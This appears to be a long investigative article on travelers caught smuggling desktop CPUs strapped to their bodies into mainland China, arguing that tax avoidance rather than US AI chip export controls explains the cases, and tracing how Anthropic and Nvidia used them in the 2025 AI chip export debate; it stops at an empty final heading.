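# Travelers Caught with Processors Strapped to Their Bodies at the Chinese Border, and What the Cases Show About AI Chip Smuggling

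## The seizures: what was found, and at which borders

In 2022 and 2023, customs officers in southern China stopped several travelers who were walking into the mainland with hundreds of computer processors taped to their bodies. The customs service publicized the cases with photographs, and technology sites around the world reported them as light news. The cases mattered more later because they happened around the time the United States put broad limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China, in October 2022. American policymakers have debated ever since how many of those chips still get through. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic cited this kind of smuggling, including the fake pregnancy, when it argued for strict controls.

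The travelers were carrying central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in every computer. In the photographs, the CPUs appear to be ordinary desktop models. Nobody reported a graphics processing unit (GPU) or an AI chip in any of the four main cases. A GPU does many calculations at once, and the consumer version sits on a graphics card that a gamer plugs into a desktop computer. In the export debate, "AI chip" means a data-center processor built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's A100, H100 or B200, which are much more powerful than consumer GPUs.

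Hong Kong and Macau belong to China but are separate customs territories, so anyone walking from either into the mainland must clear mainland customs. Travelers with something to declare fill in a form and take a red channel, and everyone else takes a green one. The current rule comes from China's General Administration of Customs, 海关总署 (2025), but travelers in 2022 and 2023 had the same two channels. Under the Shenzhen Customs' *Simple Guidelines for Customs Clearance Procedures for Incoming and Outgoing Passengers*, from November 2021, a mainland resident could bring in no more than 5,000 yuan (between $700 and $800) of personal purchases duty-free. Someone who crossed to Hong Kong or Macau more than once in 15 days could bring only what the journey required, and anything beyond a reasonable amount for personal use counted as commercial goods. The guidelines describe X-ray screening for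 luggage but not for people, which is presumably why travelers hid the chips under their clothing.

### Four cases at Gongbei and Qingmao

The original notices are in Chinese, and two of the four cases can be traced to them fairly closely. For the first, Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Tapes 160 Intel CPUs to Body, Gets Busted Entering China* reproduces a machine translation of the whole customs post. For the second, Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022) cites the customs statement directly, and Liu's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* names the port.

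The sources for the 2023 cases are less direct. Shilov, in *Man Attempts Smuggling 239 CPUs Worth $50K into China*, relied on the Chinese technology site MyDrivers and did not name the port. Ubergizmo's *Man caught in China smuggling 46k worth of Intel CPUs* (2023) gives the port and the date, and credits the customs administration. Szewczyk's account of the June case, in *A smuggler spotted walking with 'abnormal posture' was found to be carrying*, comes originally from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

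| Date | Port | Direction | Goods | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2022 | Gongbei | Macau to Zhuhai | 160 Intel CPUs, 16 folding phones | about $42,000 for the CPUs (press estimate) | Tom's Hardware |
| 25 November 2022 | Gongbei | Macau to Zhuhai | 202 CPUs, nine smartphones | no official figure | Bloomberg; Liu |
| 16 March 2023 | Gongbei | Macau to Zhuhai | 239 Intel Core i5-13400F CPUs | about $50,000 | Shilov; Ubergizmo |
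| 29 June 2023 | Qingmao | Macau to Zhuhai | 306 CPUs, brand undisclosed | no figure | Szewczyk |

The first man, surnamed Zeng, came through the "no declaration" lane at about one in the morning with the chips taped to his calves, waist and abdomen. Officers thought he was walking oddly. The notice treats the case as an evasion of customs supervision and reminds travelers that they may carry only a reasonable quantity for their own use.

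In November an officer asked a woman who looked heavily pregnant how far along she was. She said five or six months, but her belly was third-trimester size, and a search found processors and phones under a prosthetic. The man with 239 chips wore loose black clothes and looked bloated. The traveler at Qingmao, who had packets of CPUs around his waist, legs and back, also gave himself away by his walk. Temsamani, in *Core blimey! Smuggler straps 306 CPUs in girdle*, weighed a comparable Intel chip at 29 grams and calculated that the load of 306 weighed 8.9 kilograms before packaging.

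The reported values are mostly journalists' estimates, precise enough only to place the totals in the tens of thousands of dollars. One photograph in the first case showed a Core i5-12600KF, and Tom's Hardware calculated $42,240 by assuming that all 160 chips were that model. A Taiwanese report, *有人在身上貼滿「160 個」Intel 第 12 代 CPU 試圖走私闖海關*, made the same assumption but used the mainland price of 2,099 yuan, for a total of 335,800 yuan, or about $53,000. (At that price, three chips exceed the 5,000-yuan allowance.) The $50,000 figure for the 239 chips matches the American retail price of $210 each, while Ubergizmo gives $46,000. For the pregnancy case, Mayersen wrote in *Woman tries to enter China with over 200 Intel CPUs* that the chips could be worth as much as $100,000 if all of them were high-end.

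Either of two explanations would be enough to explain why the smuggled processors were Intel's. Tom's Hardware notes that Intel's desktop chips have flat contacts on the underside, whereas AMD's at the time had rows of pins that bend under pressure, which made them less suitable for strapping to the body. Liu thinks Intel's market share is a sufficient explanation.

Smugglers had used this method before 2022. Endicott reported in *CPU smugglers resort to Wolf of Wall Street tactics, get caught* that on 16 June 2021 Hong Kong customs stopped two drivers at the Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge with 256 Intel processors held to their bodies with cling film. Ten days later, officers at the same bridge found another 52 processors between the front seats of a vehicle.

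People also carry other electronics this way. About a week before the Qingmao case, someone tried to bring in 420 solid-state drives from Macau. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *珠海拱北海关查获旅客人身绑藏旧手机 40 台* (2026) that on 10 September 2026 officers at Gongbei noticed a woman pressing close to the crowd in the green channel and found 40 used phones bound to her waist and legs with plastic film.

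### The Hong Kong–Shenzhen border

The Gongbei and Qingmao crossings both connect Macau to Zhuhai. Later retellings often put the cases in Shenzhen, which lies across the Pearl River estuary and borders Hong Kong. A notice from China's Exit and Entry Administration (2024) places Gongbei Port in Zhuhai and Shenzhen Bay Port in Shenzhen, and Qingmao Customs is a branch of Gongbei Customs.

The reported location understandably changed between accounts. Shilov's article names no port, and a reader asked in the comments which border the man had been crossing. Both Temsamani and Zuhair, in *China Customs Intercepts Individual Smuggling 306 Intel CPUs Strapped Around His Stomach*, explained a seizure on the Macau border by citing Hong Kong's lack of value-added tax.

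No customs notice or news report has surfaced of a traveler caught with CPUs or GPUs on their body in 2022 or 2023 at the Futian, Luohu, Huanggang or Shenzhen Bay crossings between Shenzhen and Hong Kong. This is weak evidence that there were no such cases, because mainland notices from those years are hard to find online even for the Gongbei seizures, which certainly happened. Still, the 2022 cases could plausibly have clustered at Macau, since normal travel between Hong Kong and the mainland did not fully resume until 6 February 2023.

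The nearest match came three days after that reopening, when Hong Kong Customs (2023) arrested a 39-year-old man on his way into the mainland at Shenzhen Bay with 40 mobile phones strapped under his armpits and around his waist. The technique was already in use on this border in 2015, when mainland officers stopped a mother and her two daughters with 80 iPhones, 65 of them on the girls, on Chung Ying Street, which the boundary divides (Hong Kong Free Press, *Shenzhen mum arrested for allegedly using daughters to smuggle 80 iPhones*, 2015). In the summer of 2026, officers at nearby Shatoujiao found 1,559 cultured pearls hidden between a woman's legs. She admitted to carrying them for someone else for a fee, according to the Shenzhen news site 深圳新闻网 (*女子裆部藏匿1559粒珍珠进境被查*, 2026).

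CPUs do cross from Hong Kong to Shenzhen illegally, and in greater numbers than a person could wear. They go by car:

- In May 2018 Hong Kong Customs found 2,203 of them behind a false compartment at Shenzhen Bay, worth about HK$2.45 million.
- In June 2024, at the same crossing, Hong Kong Customs took 596 from a car with hidden spaces in its rear and trunk. The valuation was HK$12 million, or roughly US$2,600 a chip, which points to server processors and not to gaming parts.
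- In November 2025 Hong Kong Customs seized 1,386 CPUs and 1,700 solid-state drives from two cars at Heung Yuen Wai, the Hong Kong side of Shenzhen's Liantang Port.

Smugglers also move processors in bulk on the Macau route. Tom's Hardware's *780 Intel CPUs Seized In $137,000 Smuggling Operation Bust* reports that mainland officers at Gongbei found 780 Intel processors in the engine of a cross-border bus. That is more than twice as many as the Qingmao traveler carried.

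### The lobsters

People often mention another case together with these, although nobody in it had anything strapped to the body. On 28 April 2023 Hong Kong Customs (2023) intercepted a private car at the Hong Kong end of the Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge. The car was leaving Hong Kong and had been declared empty. Officers found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 computer display cards in the boot, and arrested the driver and his passenger. The press release doesn't mention mainland customs or give a destination, and the bridge leads to both Zhuhai and Macau.

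Customs described the cards as "high-value" in its release but did not name a model. The press identified them as Nvidia Quadro K2200s, a workstation graphics card from 2014. Customs valued the cards and lobsters together at "about $600,000". Hong Kong Customs uses the dollar sign alone for Hong Kong dollars, though some outlets read the figure as US dollars. In the phone case at Shenzhen Bay, for example, its "$35,000" appears as HK$35,000 in Hong Kong Free Press' *Man with 40 mobile phones strapped to his body arrested* (2023). The whole cargo was therefore worth around US$77,000. Even if the lobsters were worth nothing, that is about US$1,100 a card, far below the price of an A100 or H100. Reading the total as US dollars gives up to $8,600 a card, which would make the cards look more like AI chips.

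### How the stories traveled

Few of the English-language writers worked from a customs notice. Usually, the customs service published a post and MyDrivers (Kuai Technology in Chinese) turned it into an article. An English hardware site then summarized that article, and other English sites summarized the summary. For the March 2022 case, Thubron's *Man tries to smuggle 160 CPUs and 16 folding phones through customs* credits MyDrivers by way of the site VideoCardz. Neowin's *Man caught smuggling 239 Intel Core CPUs* (2023) drew on PC Gamer, which drew on Kuai Technology. Coverage of the June 2023 case started with People's Daily instead, and Szewczyk picked it up through Tom's Hardware.

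Every account of the four main cases gives the same counts of 160, 202, 239 and 306. Most of the errors are about where the seizures happened and what was seized.

Later coverage distorted the pregnancy case most. Bloomberg reported that the woman was entering Zhuhai from Macau. PC Gamer's *'Pregnant' smuggler caught after 200 CPUs are found in her prosthetic belly* had her returning to Macau, and HotHardware's *Chinese Woman Busted Faking Pregnancy At Customs* placed her at an airport. Mayersen called Macau an independent territory. Later reports also identified the nine smartphones as iPhones, which Mayersen at least based on a photograph. By the following year, Shilov was dating the seizure to December.

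TweakTown's *CPU smuggler busted with 256 x Intel CPUs strapped to his body* also misreported the 2021 bridge seizures. It added the 52 chips from the second vehicle to the 256 from the first incident, attributed all 308 to one man, and described him as smuggling them out of China.

The chip models are less certain than the headlines suggest. Neowin reports that at least some of the 239 chips were Core i5-13400Fs, while Shilov reports that all of them were. Customs did not disclose the brand of the chips seized at Qingmao. Szewczyk guessed that they were an older Intel type for high-end desktops, and Temsamani guessed Intel's ninth generation. Zuhair names Intel outright in the headline, but in the article infers the brand from the look of the components on the back of the chips. All three guesses are desktop CPUs, so the uncertainty does not extend to whether they were AI chips.

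Ubergizmo also tied the seizure of the 239 gaming processors to American trade restrictions, which it said had forced Chinese scientific and governing bodies to use consumer PC parts for research, including AI and military work. Shilov's account of the seizure includes neither claim.

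## Why the couriers did it: Chinese tax or American export controls

Chinese tax fits the body-strapping cases much better than American export controls do, mainly because the American rules on AI chips did not cover what the couriers were carrying. The mainland taxed processors and Macau did not, so anyone who carried them in undeclared saved money. Ubergizmo, however, blamed American restrictions for the March 2023 seizure. The case hardest to explain by tax is a carload of server processors from 2024.

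### The tax saving

In *China Customs Thwart Attempt To Smuggle Thousands of CPUs, Memory, SSDs*, Mujtaba attributes the smuggling to the extra profit vendors can make because value-added tax (VAT) is 13% in mainland China and zero in Hong Kong. Macau has no VAT either. Processors normally enter China free of customs duty, so VAT is most of the tax a smuggler can avoid.

Travelers could not get out of the tax by calling the chips personal belongings, because hundreds of processors count as commercial goods.

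The 239 Core i5-13400F chips from March 2023 are a good example because their model and price are known. At Shilov's price of $210 each, VAT on the $50,000 load would be about $6,500, or $27 a chip. By the same method, VAT on the 160 chips from March 2022 would have been about $5,500. TechPowerUp's *Core i5-13400F* gives a launch price of $196, which would make the 2023 load worth $46,800 and is probably the source of Ubergizmo's lower figure.

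Smuggling to avoid a 13% tax is profitable only if the tax saved exceeds the value of the goods lost. If customs confiscates the whole load whenever it catches a courier, that means it must catch fewer than about one load in eight. The courier's pay lowers that limit, but none of the reports gives a figure for it.

Smugglers may also have earned more than the tax they avoided, because mainland prices were higher for other reasons. The estimates for the March 2022 load used an American price of $264 per chip and a mainland price of about $331. Adding 13% VAT to the American price gives $298, so the tax accounts for only about half of the difference. The comparison is rough because nobody reported what the chips cost in Macau.

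On the other hand, a registered business can normally deduct the VAT it pays on imports from the VAT it collects on sales. A shop that sold all 239 chips with proper invoices would get the $6,500 back. The tax is worth evading mainly for someone who sells without invoices, and there were many such sellers. In its report on the 780 CPUs found in a bus, Tom's Hardware describes a big Chinese grey market in processors, graphics cards and solid-state drives, where buyers pay less but get no manufacturer's warranty.

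The smuggling of other goods supports the tax explanation. The couriers of March and November 2022 carried smartphones along with the CPUs, and Bloomberg reports that people smuggle iPhones into China because import taxes make them more expensive there than in Hong Kong and Macau. *A Smuggler Was Caught With 102 iPhones Strapped to Her Body* (Reisinger, 2017) described the same method five years before the AI chip controls. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese customs also found a shipment of AMD graphics cards around the time of the March 2022 case, which someone had mislabeled to lower their declared value. Those importers were bringing the cards in through customs and only wanted to pay less duty.

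### What the American rules covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote the first broad rule on AI chips. The part that covers the chips themselves took effect on 21 October 2022. It required a license to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting memory.
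- It scored at least 4,800 for computing performance. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800.

The October 2023 rule, available in full on GovInfo, dropped the first condition and kept the 4,800 threshold. It also added lower thresholds based on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip that scores at least 1,600 now falls under the main control if its density is 5.92 or more. A second tier covers chips that score 2,400 to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Chips that score below 1,600 don't need a license under this rule. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if they score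 below 4,800.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy for buyers in China and Macau. It now reviews license applications case by case for chips that score under 21,000 and stay below a limit on memory bandwidth.

An upper limit for a desktop CPU is easy to calculate. Intel gives the ten-core Core i5-13400F a top speed of 4.6 gigahertz, and the chip's faster cores can perform at most 32 operations of 32 bits in each clock cycle. If all ten cores could do that at top speed, which they can't, the chip would perform about 1.5 trillion operations a second and score 47. The table gives upper limits for two other Intel chips, calculated the same way. The score for the Quadro K2200, the graphics card that the press identified in the lobster case, is based on the 1.4 trillion operations a second listed in Puget Systems' *PNY Quadro K2200 PCI E 4GB*.

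| Chip | Where it turned up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Core i9-10900K | Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge, June 2021 | 54 |
| Core i5-12600KF | Gongbei, March 2022 | 50 |
| Core i5-13400F | Gongbei, March 2023 | 47 |
| Quadro K2200 | Car with lobsters, April 2023 | 45 |
| Nvidia A100 | AI chip, for comparison | 4,992 |

Each seized chip scores about a hundredth of the threshold. All 239 Core i5s together would score about 11,000, slightly more than two A100s. The K2200 also falls far short of the data-transfer condition because its connection carries only about 16 gigabytes a second.

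Nobody can classify the unidentified chips from Qingmao with certainty, but no desktop CPU on sale in mid-2023 came close to 4,800.

The reseller Apollo Office Systems lists a 13th-generation Core i5, with specifications that match the 13400F, under export class 5A992C, which covers mass-market products with encryption. Exporting these products to countries such as Iran and North Korea requires a license, but exporting them to China requires one only if they also reach the AI chip thresholds.

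American law also restricts sales to certain buyers, whatever the chip. The October 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, and a separate provision covers fast microprocessors for military users. Shipping a Core i5 to one of those buyers could therefore break US law. No report connects any of the couriers to such a buyer.

The dates also weaken the export-control explanation. Officers stopped Zeng with his 160 CPUs on 9 March 2022, seven months before the first export-control rule. The 2021 seizures at the bridge, of chips that TweakTown identified as Core i7-10700s and Core i9-10900Ks, came more than a year before that rule.

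### What the charges tell us

Mainland customs enforces Chinese law, and its notice about Zeng does not mention American licenses.

China did not prohibit imports of AI chips in 2022 and 2023, and its limits on Nvidia chips came later. A traveler with an H100 could have declared it at Gongbei and paid the tax. Hiding the chip would have avoided the tax and kept it out of customs records, but the chip would still have lacked a US license.

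Hong Kong prosecutes the drivers under its own Import and Export Ordinance for exporting "unmanifested cargo", meaning goods missing from the vehicle's cargo declaration. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison and a fine of HK$2 million. Hong Kong Customs (2023) brought the same charge against a driver with smuggled ordinary computer memory. When officers arrested the man with 40 phones at Shenzhen Bay, Hong Kong Free Press noted that exporting radio transmitters requires a Hong Kong license, but the press releases on CPUs don't mention a license.

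None of these charges is for breaking US law, but that doesn't rule out a violation, because a carload of undeclared H100s would also be unmanifested cargo. The goods the smugglers carried are much better evidence than the charges.

### The cars, 2018 to 2026

CPUs were being smuggled years before the American controls of October 2022, so those controls did not create the trade. Hong Kong Customs found the 2,203 CPUs at Shenzhen Bay in May 2018, and another 1,824 in a spare tire at the same crossing a year later (Hong Kong Customs, 2019). The first load was worth about HK$1,100 (US$140) a chip and the second about HK$1,500 (just under US$200), which are prices for ordinary desktop parts.

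Similar seizures continued after the American export controls. Hong Kong Customs (2023) found electronic parts worth about HK$8 million in a private car in November 2023. In November 2025, the agency seized CPUs and solid-state drives worth an average of about HK$1,500 each from two cars.

In July 2026 Hong Kong Customs (2026) found about 225,000 "electronic chips" in the trunk of a car at Shenzhen Bay. Customs did not say what type they were, but the load was worth HK$6.25 million. That is about HK$28 a chip, or less than US$4, so they were not AI chips.

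This record shows that the trade began before the controls and that much of it still involves cheap goods. A handful of press releases can't show whether the trade grew after 2022, because the number of seizures also depends on how thoroughly customs officers search.

### The 596 server processors

The 596 CPUs from June 2024 were much more expensive. According to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong customs seizes 596 high-end CPUs in cross-border smuggling case* (2024), customs investigator Ho Ting-chun said they were server processors supporting AI and cloud services, and that smugglers were rarely caught with such powerful CPUs.

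The Register's *Hong Kong authorities halt alleged smuggler shifting 596 'high-end' CPUs to China* (2024) used an image search to identify the processors as recent Intel Xeons, but could not determine the model. Given the price and Ho's description, The Register thought they might be subject to US sanctions. The model matters because Intel's Xeons from 2023 onward have built-in units for AI calculations, which can raise the largest chips' scores above 1,600.

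These processors were probably much older. Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler busted with 596 Intel Xeon CPUs valued at $1.5 million* describes the design as looking like a previous generation. heise online's *Curiosities in the Far East* identifies the model as apparently a Xeon Gold from the 61xx series, released in 2017, based on the start of a model number visible in the customs photograph and the matching layout of contacts and components on the back.

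According to heise online, the fastest chip in that series is the Xeon Gold 6152, with 22 cores and a top speed of 3.7 gigahertz. Even if every core performed 64 operations of 32 bits per cycle, the most its design allows, the chip would score about 167, roughly a tenth of the lowest threshold in the 2023 rule.

The valuation of HK$12 million is harder to explain. It works out to about US$2,600 a chip, around twelve times the €200 that heise online gives as the German price of a 6152. At €200 each, the load would have been worth only about €120,000. Customs may have used Intel's original list prices, which ran from about $1,700 to $3,700 for most of the series. Heise online found the valuation absurd, but it had misread the Hong Kong dollars as US dollars.

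Ho presented the case as tax evasion and estimated that the smugglers would have avoided about HK$3 million in tax. That is 25% of the customs valuation, whereas VAT alone would be 13%, or HK$1.56 million. The reports don't explain the difference.

The export-control explanation is more plausible here than for the desktop chips. Heise online notes that AMD and Intel need special US licenses to supply many Chinese companies, and thinks this is why China has such a large grey market in server hardware. A blacklisted company running a data center could have a use for 596 old Xeons and no legal way to buy them. It might also want to avoid the tax. Customs was still investigating where the chips came from and where they were going, and heise online did not rule out Russia as the final destination.

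### Shortages and prices

American controls could also have encouraged smuggling indirectly, by making all chips scarcer and more expensive. Bloomberg made a version of this argument in its report on the woman with the fake pregnancy. It described an underground market of hundreds of middlemen that had emerged since the global chip shortage began in 2020, and said that the October 2022 controls had disrupted it further. Second-hand and outdated chips could sell there for 500 times their original cost. Coverage of the March 2022 case also mentioned the shortage, including Digital Trends' *Smuggler caught with 160 Intel CPUs strapped to his body*, although that article suggested tax evasion as the motive.

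Shortages probably made electronics more attractive to smugglers in 2021 and early 2022, but the American controls did not exist yet. Markups of 500 times have little to do with desktop CPUs. Bloomberg linked its report to an earlier one about carmakers desperate for parts, and a carmaker may pay almost anything for a cheap component that is holding up production. Even at ten times its usual price, a Core i5 would have cost about $2,000. The mainland price used for the March 2022 load was only about a quarter above the American price.

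Ubergizmo itself reported that buyers in China were getting these parts at consumer prices from online shops such as AliExpress. In the grey market that Tom's Hardware described, processors cost less than in ordinary shops, which makes sense if sellers are avoiding tax. If the controls had made desktop CPUs scarce, smuggled ones should have cost more.

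## How the cases entered the argument over AI chip exports

In April 2025 Anthropic cited the fake pregnancy and the lobster car as examples of smugglers getting around American export controls. Nvidia replied that these were "tall tales". Both seizures happened, but the controls did not cover the CPUs and probably did not cover the graphics cards. The exchange was part of a bigger disagreement about whether AI chips were reaching China at all, and Nvidia's chief executive has since changed his position on that question.

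### The diffusion rule

Both companies were trying to influence the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or the diffusion rule, a regulation the Biden administration published in January 2025. Earlier controls on AI chips targeted China and some other countries. The new rule would have limited exports to most of the world, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries.

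Anthropic's 2025 blog post *Securing America's compute advantage* describes the rule's three tiers. Close allies would face few restrictions, most other countries some limits, and adversaries strict controls. According to Combs's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, the first tier included Japan, the UK and South Korea, and the second included Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates. China was in the third, along with Russia and Iran.

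Nvidia and Microsoft opposed the rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that American chipmakers were already being pushed out of China and that the rule would force them to retreat from the rest of the world too, while the Chinese company Huawei stepped in (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Fortune reported that President Trump had decided by 17 May to cancel the rule.

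### Anthropic's argument

In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, Anthropic asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule. It argued that better AI models need more computing power and that Chinese chipmakers were far from being able to supply enough. It quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power to get the same results. Anthropic also said that by 2027, countries using older chips could be paying ten times as much to train a model.

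Anthropic also opposed any delay because it expected extremely powerful AI as early as late 2026 or 2027. It said Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips before the May deadline and rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries to get around the existing controls. It favored a worldwide licensing requirement to counter the shell companies.

The company asked for three changes:

- Second-tier countries with secure data centers should be able to get more chips if they signed agreements with the United States to prevent smuggling.
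- The government should lower the limit on license-free orders. A buyer in a second-tier country could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a license, and the order would not count toward the country's cap. The blog post warned that smugglers could place several orders just under the limit. Anthropic did not propose a new number.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security should get more money for enforcement.

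### The four smuggling cases in the filing

To show that smuggling was a serious problem, Anthropic gave four examples.

| Case | Goods | Value | AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake pregnancy, 2022 | 202 Intel CPUs | no official figure | No |
| Lobster car, 2023 | 70 graphics cards | about US$77,000, including the lobsters | Very unlikely |
| South Korea, 2020 to 2023 | 53,000 communications chips | $12 million, according to the filing | No |
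| Singapore | servers with Nvidia chips | $390 million, according to the filing | Probably |

The filing called the fake pregnancy and the lobsters "creative methods to circumvent export controls". It cited a December 2022 article on the hardware site WCCFtech for the pregnancy (footnote 44) and a 2023 PC Magazine article for the lobsters (footnote 45). Both articles cover the right events, but the WCCFtech headline says that the woman was trying to evade customs and had Intel Alder Lake CPUs, which are ordinary PC processors. The footnote therefore showed that her case did not involve AI chips.

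The South Korean chips weren't AI chips either. The filing called them "banned American chips", a phrase from the headline of its source, the Tom's Hardware article *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*. According to the article, the chips convert analog signals to digital ones and have been under export restrictions since 2020 because they could conceivably be used in weapons of mass destruction.

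Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs* reports that a South Korean distributor colluded with a maker of telecommunications equipment to order more chips than the maker needed, then flew the surplus to China disguised as samples. The Korea Times' *2 Koreans caught for suspected smuggling of US chips to China* (2024) reports 144 shipments.

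The filing's $12 million for 53,000 chips works out to about $226 each. An H100 costs roughly a hundred times as much, based on Anthropic's own estimate of $40 million for 1,700. Even $226 is probably too high. The Korea Times reports that the smugglers sent 96,000 chips worth 13.9 billion won, including 53,000 controlled chips worth 11.8 billion won. At the newspaper's exchange rate, the controlled chips were worth about $8.8 million, or $167 each. Tom's Hardware valued the 53,000 at $11.6 million, but Thubron's *South Korean company smuggled $11.6 million worth of US-made chips into China* gives that figure for all 96,000. The filing's $12 million is therefore probably the value of all 96,000 chips.

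Unlike the CPU couriers, the Korean smugglers needed export permits, under South Korean law, and did not have them. Their case is a reasonable example of controlled chips reaching China through a third country, but a poor argument for the diffusion rule. The smuggling began two years before the United States restricted AI chips, and South Korea was in the rule's top tier, where little would have changed.

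The Singapore case fits Anthropic's argument much better. According to the filing, Singapore prosecutors alleged that local firms had arranged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Singapore was in the second tier, and the sum was almost ten times the value of the largest license-free order. The filing also cited a report in the technology publication The Information that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million.

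In its blog post the next day, Anthropic left out the Singapore and South Korean cases. It said that documented smuggling involved chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, then went straight to the baby bumps and the lobsters. These were the only specific cases left, so a reader could easily have thought they were part of the trade worth hundreds of millions.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia responded to the blog post on 1 May. Nolan quotes a spokesperson as saying that American firms should focus on innovation rather than tell "tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" are smuggled in baby bumps or with lobsters. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators and said that China had half of the world's AI researchers.

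Both companies had money at stake. Tighter controls would have cost Nvidia sales. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) suggests that Anthropic, which runs its models partly on Nvidia hardware, wanted to keep the chips in the United States to secure its own supply and limit competition.

Anthropic told Fortune that it stood by its filing and that dealing with shell companies, smuggling and other loopholes was critical. Its reply did not mention the baby bumps again.

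Nvidia's best argument was about the size of its systems. Huang made it more clearly on 17 May, when he said that a Grace Blackwell system, then Nvidia's flagship, weighed nearly two tons. Wccftech quotes him as saying that buyers would not be putting one "in your pocket or your backpack". Such a system can contain 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and is too large to hide under clothing. But Nvidia also sold some AI chips on individual cards, which are far smaller, and smugglers can ship whole servers as freight with false papers.

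Nvidia could have made the stronger objection that the woman was carrying another company's desktop processors. A few days later, Combs traced both stories to their sources and wrote that the hardware was "nowhere near powerful enough" to compare with the chips AI companies want.

### Who was right

Anthropic was right that the seizures happened, but it exaggerated slightly by writing "baby bumps", because its source described one woman. TechSpot understood Nvidia's statement as a denial of both incidents, despite the photographs and documents that customs had released. The statement can also be read more narrowly, as a denial that anyone smuggles AI hardware this way.

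Anthropic was wrong to say that the woman was getting around export controls, because the controls did not cover desktop CPUs. It was probably wrong about the graphics cards too. The mistake about the woman was easy to make, since officers caught her with many processors only weeks after the October 2022 controls began.

Neither seizure is evidence for or against large-scale smuggling of AI chips into China. The woman hid 202 desktop processors under her clothes, and no H100s. Anthropic was right about the smuggling, but other cases are much better evidence of it. For example, the U.S. Department of Justice has charged people with smuggling high-performance GPUs to China in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper.

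### Huang's reversal

Huang went further than Nvidia's spokesperson. On 17 May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). He also expressed confidence in Nvidia's trade partners and said its customers knew the rules and monitored themselves.

According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang testified that he had learned in 2024, the year before his statement in Taipei, of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centers, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025, a month after Huang's statement. An investigation is not proof, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but "no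 evidence" was a much stronger claim than Huang had good reason to make.

In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, started to put more pressure on the company's partners. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. Some months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust*, Huang urged Supermicro to improve its compliance and said Nvidia insisted that its partners follow the rules.

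On 1 December 2026 members of the House questioned Huang behind closed doors. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) reports that for nearly 12 hours he largely said that he didn't recall or didn't know. But he conceded under oath that some chips "had been diverted to China", according to Representative Greg Meeks, quoted in Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, said that Huang had dropped his argument that chip smuggling was "fake news".

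Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He added that the supply chain was "very complicated" because Nvidia sells chips to other companies that build the computers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

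In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened with the methods that worried senators: chip smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access to chips abroad. He did not mention couriers or lobsters. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China.

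Huang's admission was about computers, so it is consistent with his earlier point that AI systems are too big to carry by hand. But he gave up the conclusion he had drawn from that point, that no diversion was taking place.

TechSpot brought the old cases back in its coverage of the House testimony, which ran under the line "So much for those 'tall tales' about fake baby bumps and live lobsters". It noted that people smuggle hardware to avoid taxes as well as to get around bans, but it presented Huang's admission as an answer to the 2025 exchange. The admission has no bearing on the baby bump case, because the woman was carrying Intel processors. TechSpot also called the 70 graphics cards "high-end", but Hong Kong Customs had only called them "high-value".

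## How AI chips reach China, and in what numbers

At least one traveler has carried AI chips into China by hand. But in the known and alleged smuggling cases, companies outside China bought nearly all the chips in much larger orders and sent them on as freight. The best current estimate is that smugglers had moved several hundred thousand AI chips into China by the end of 2025, though the true number could be less than half that or more than double it.

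### What a person can carry

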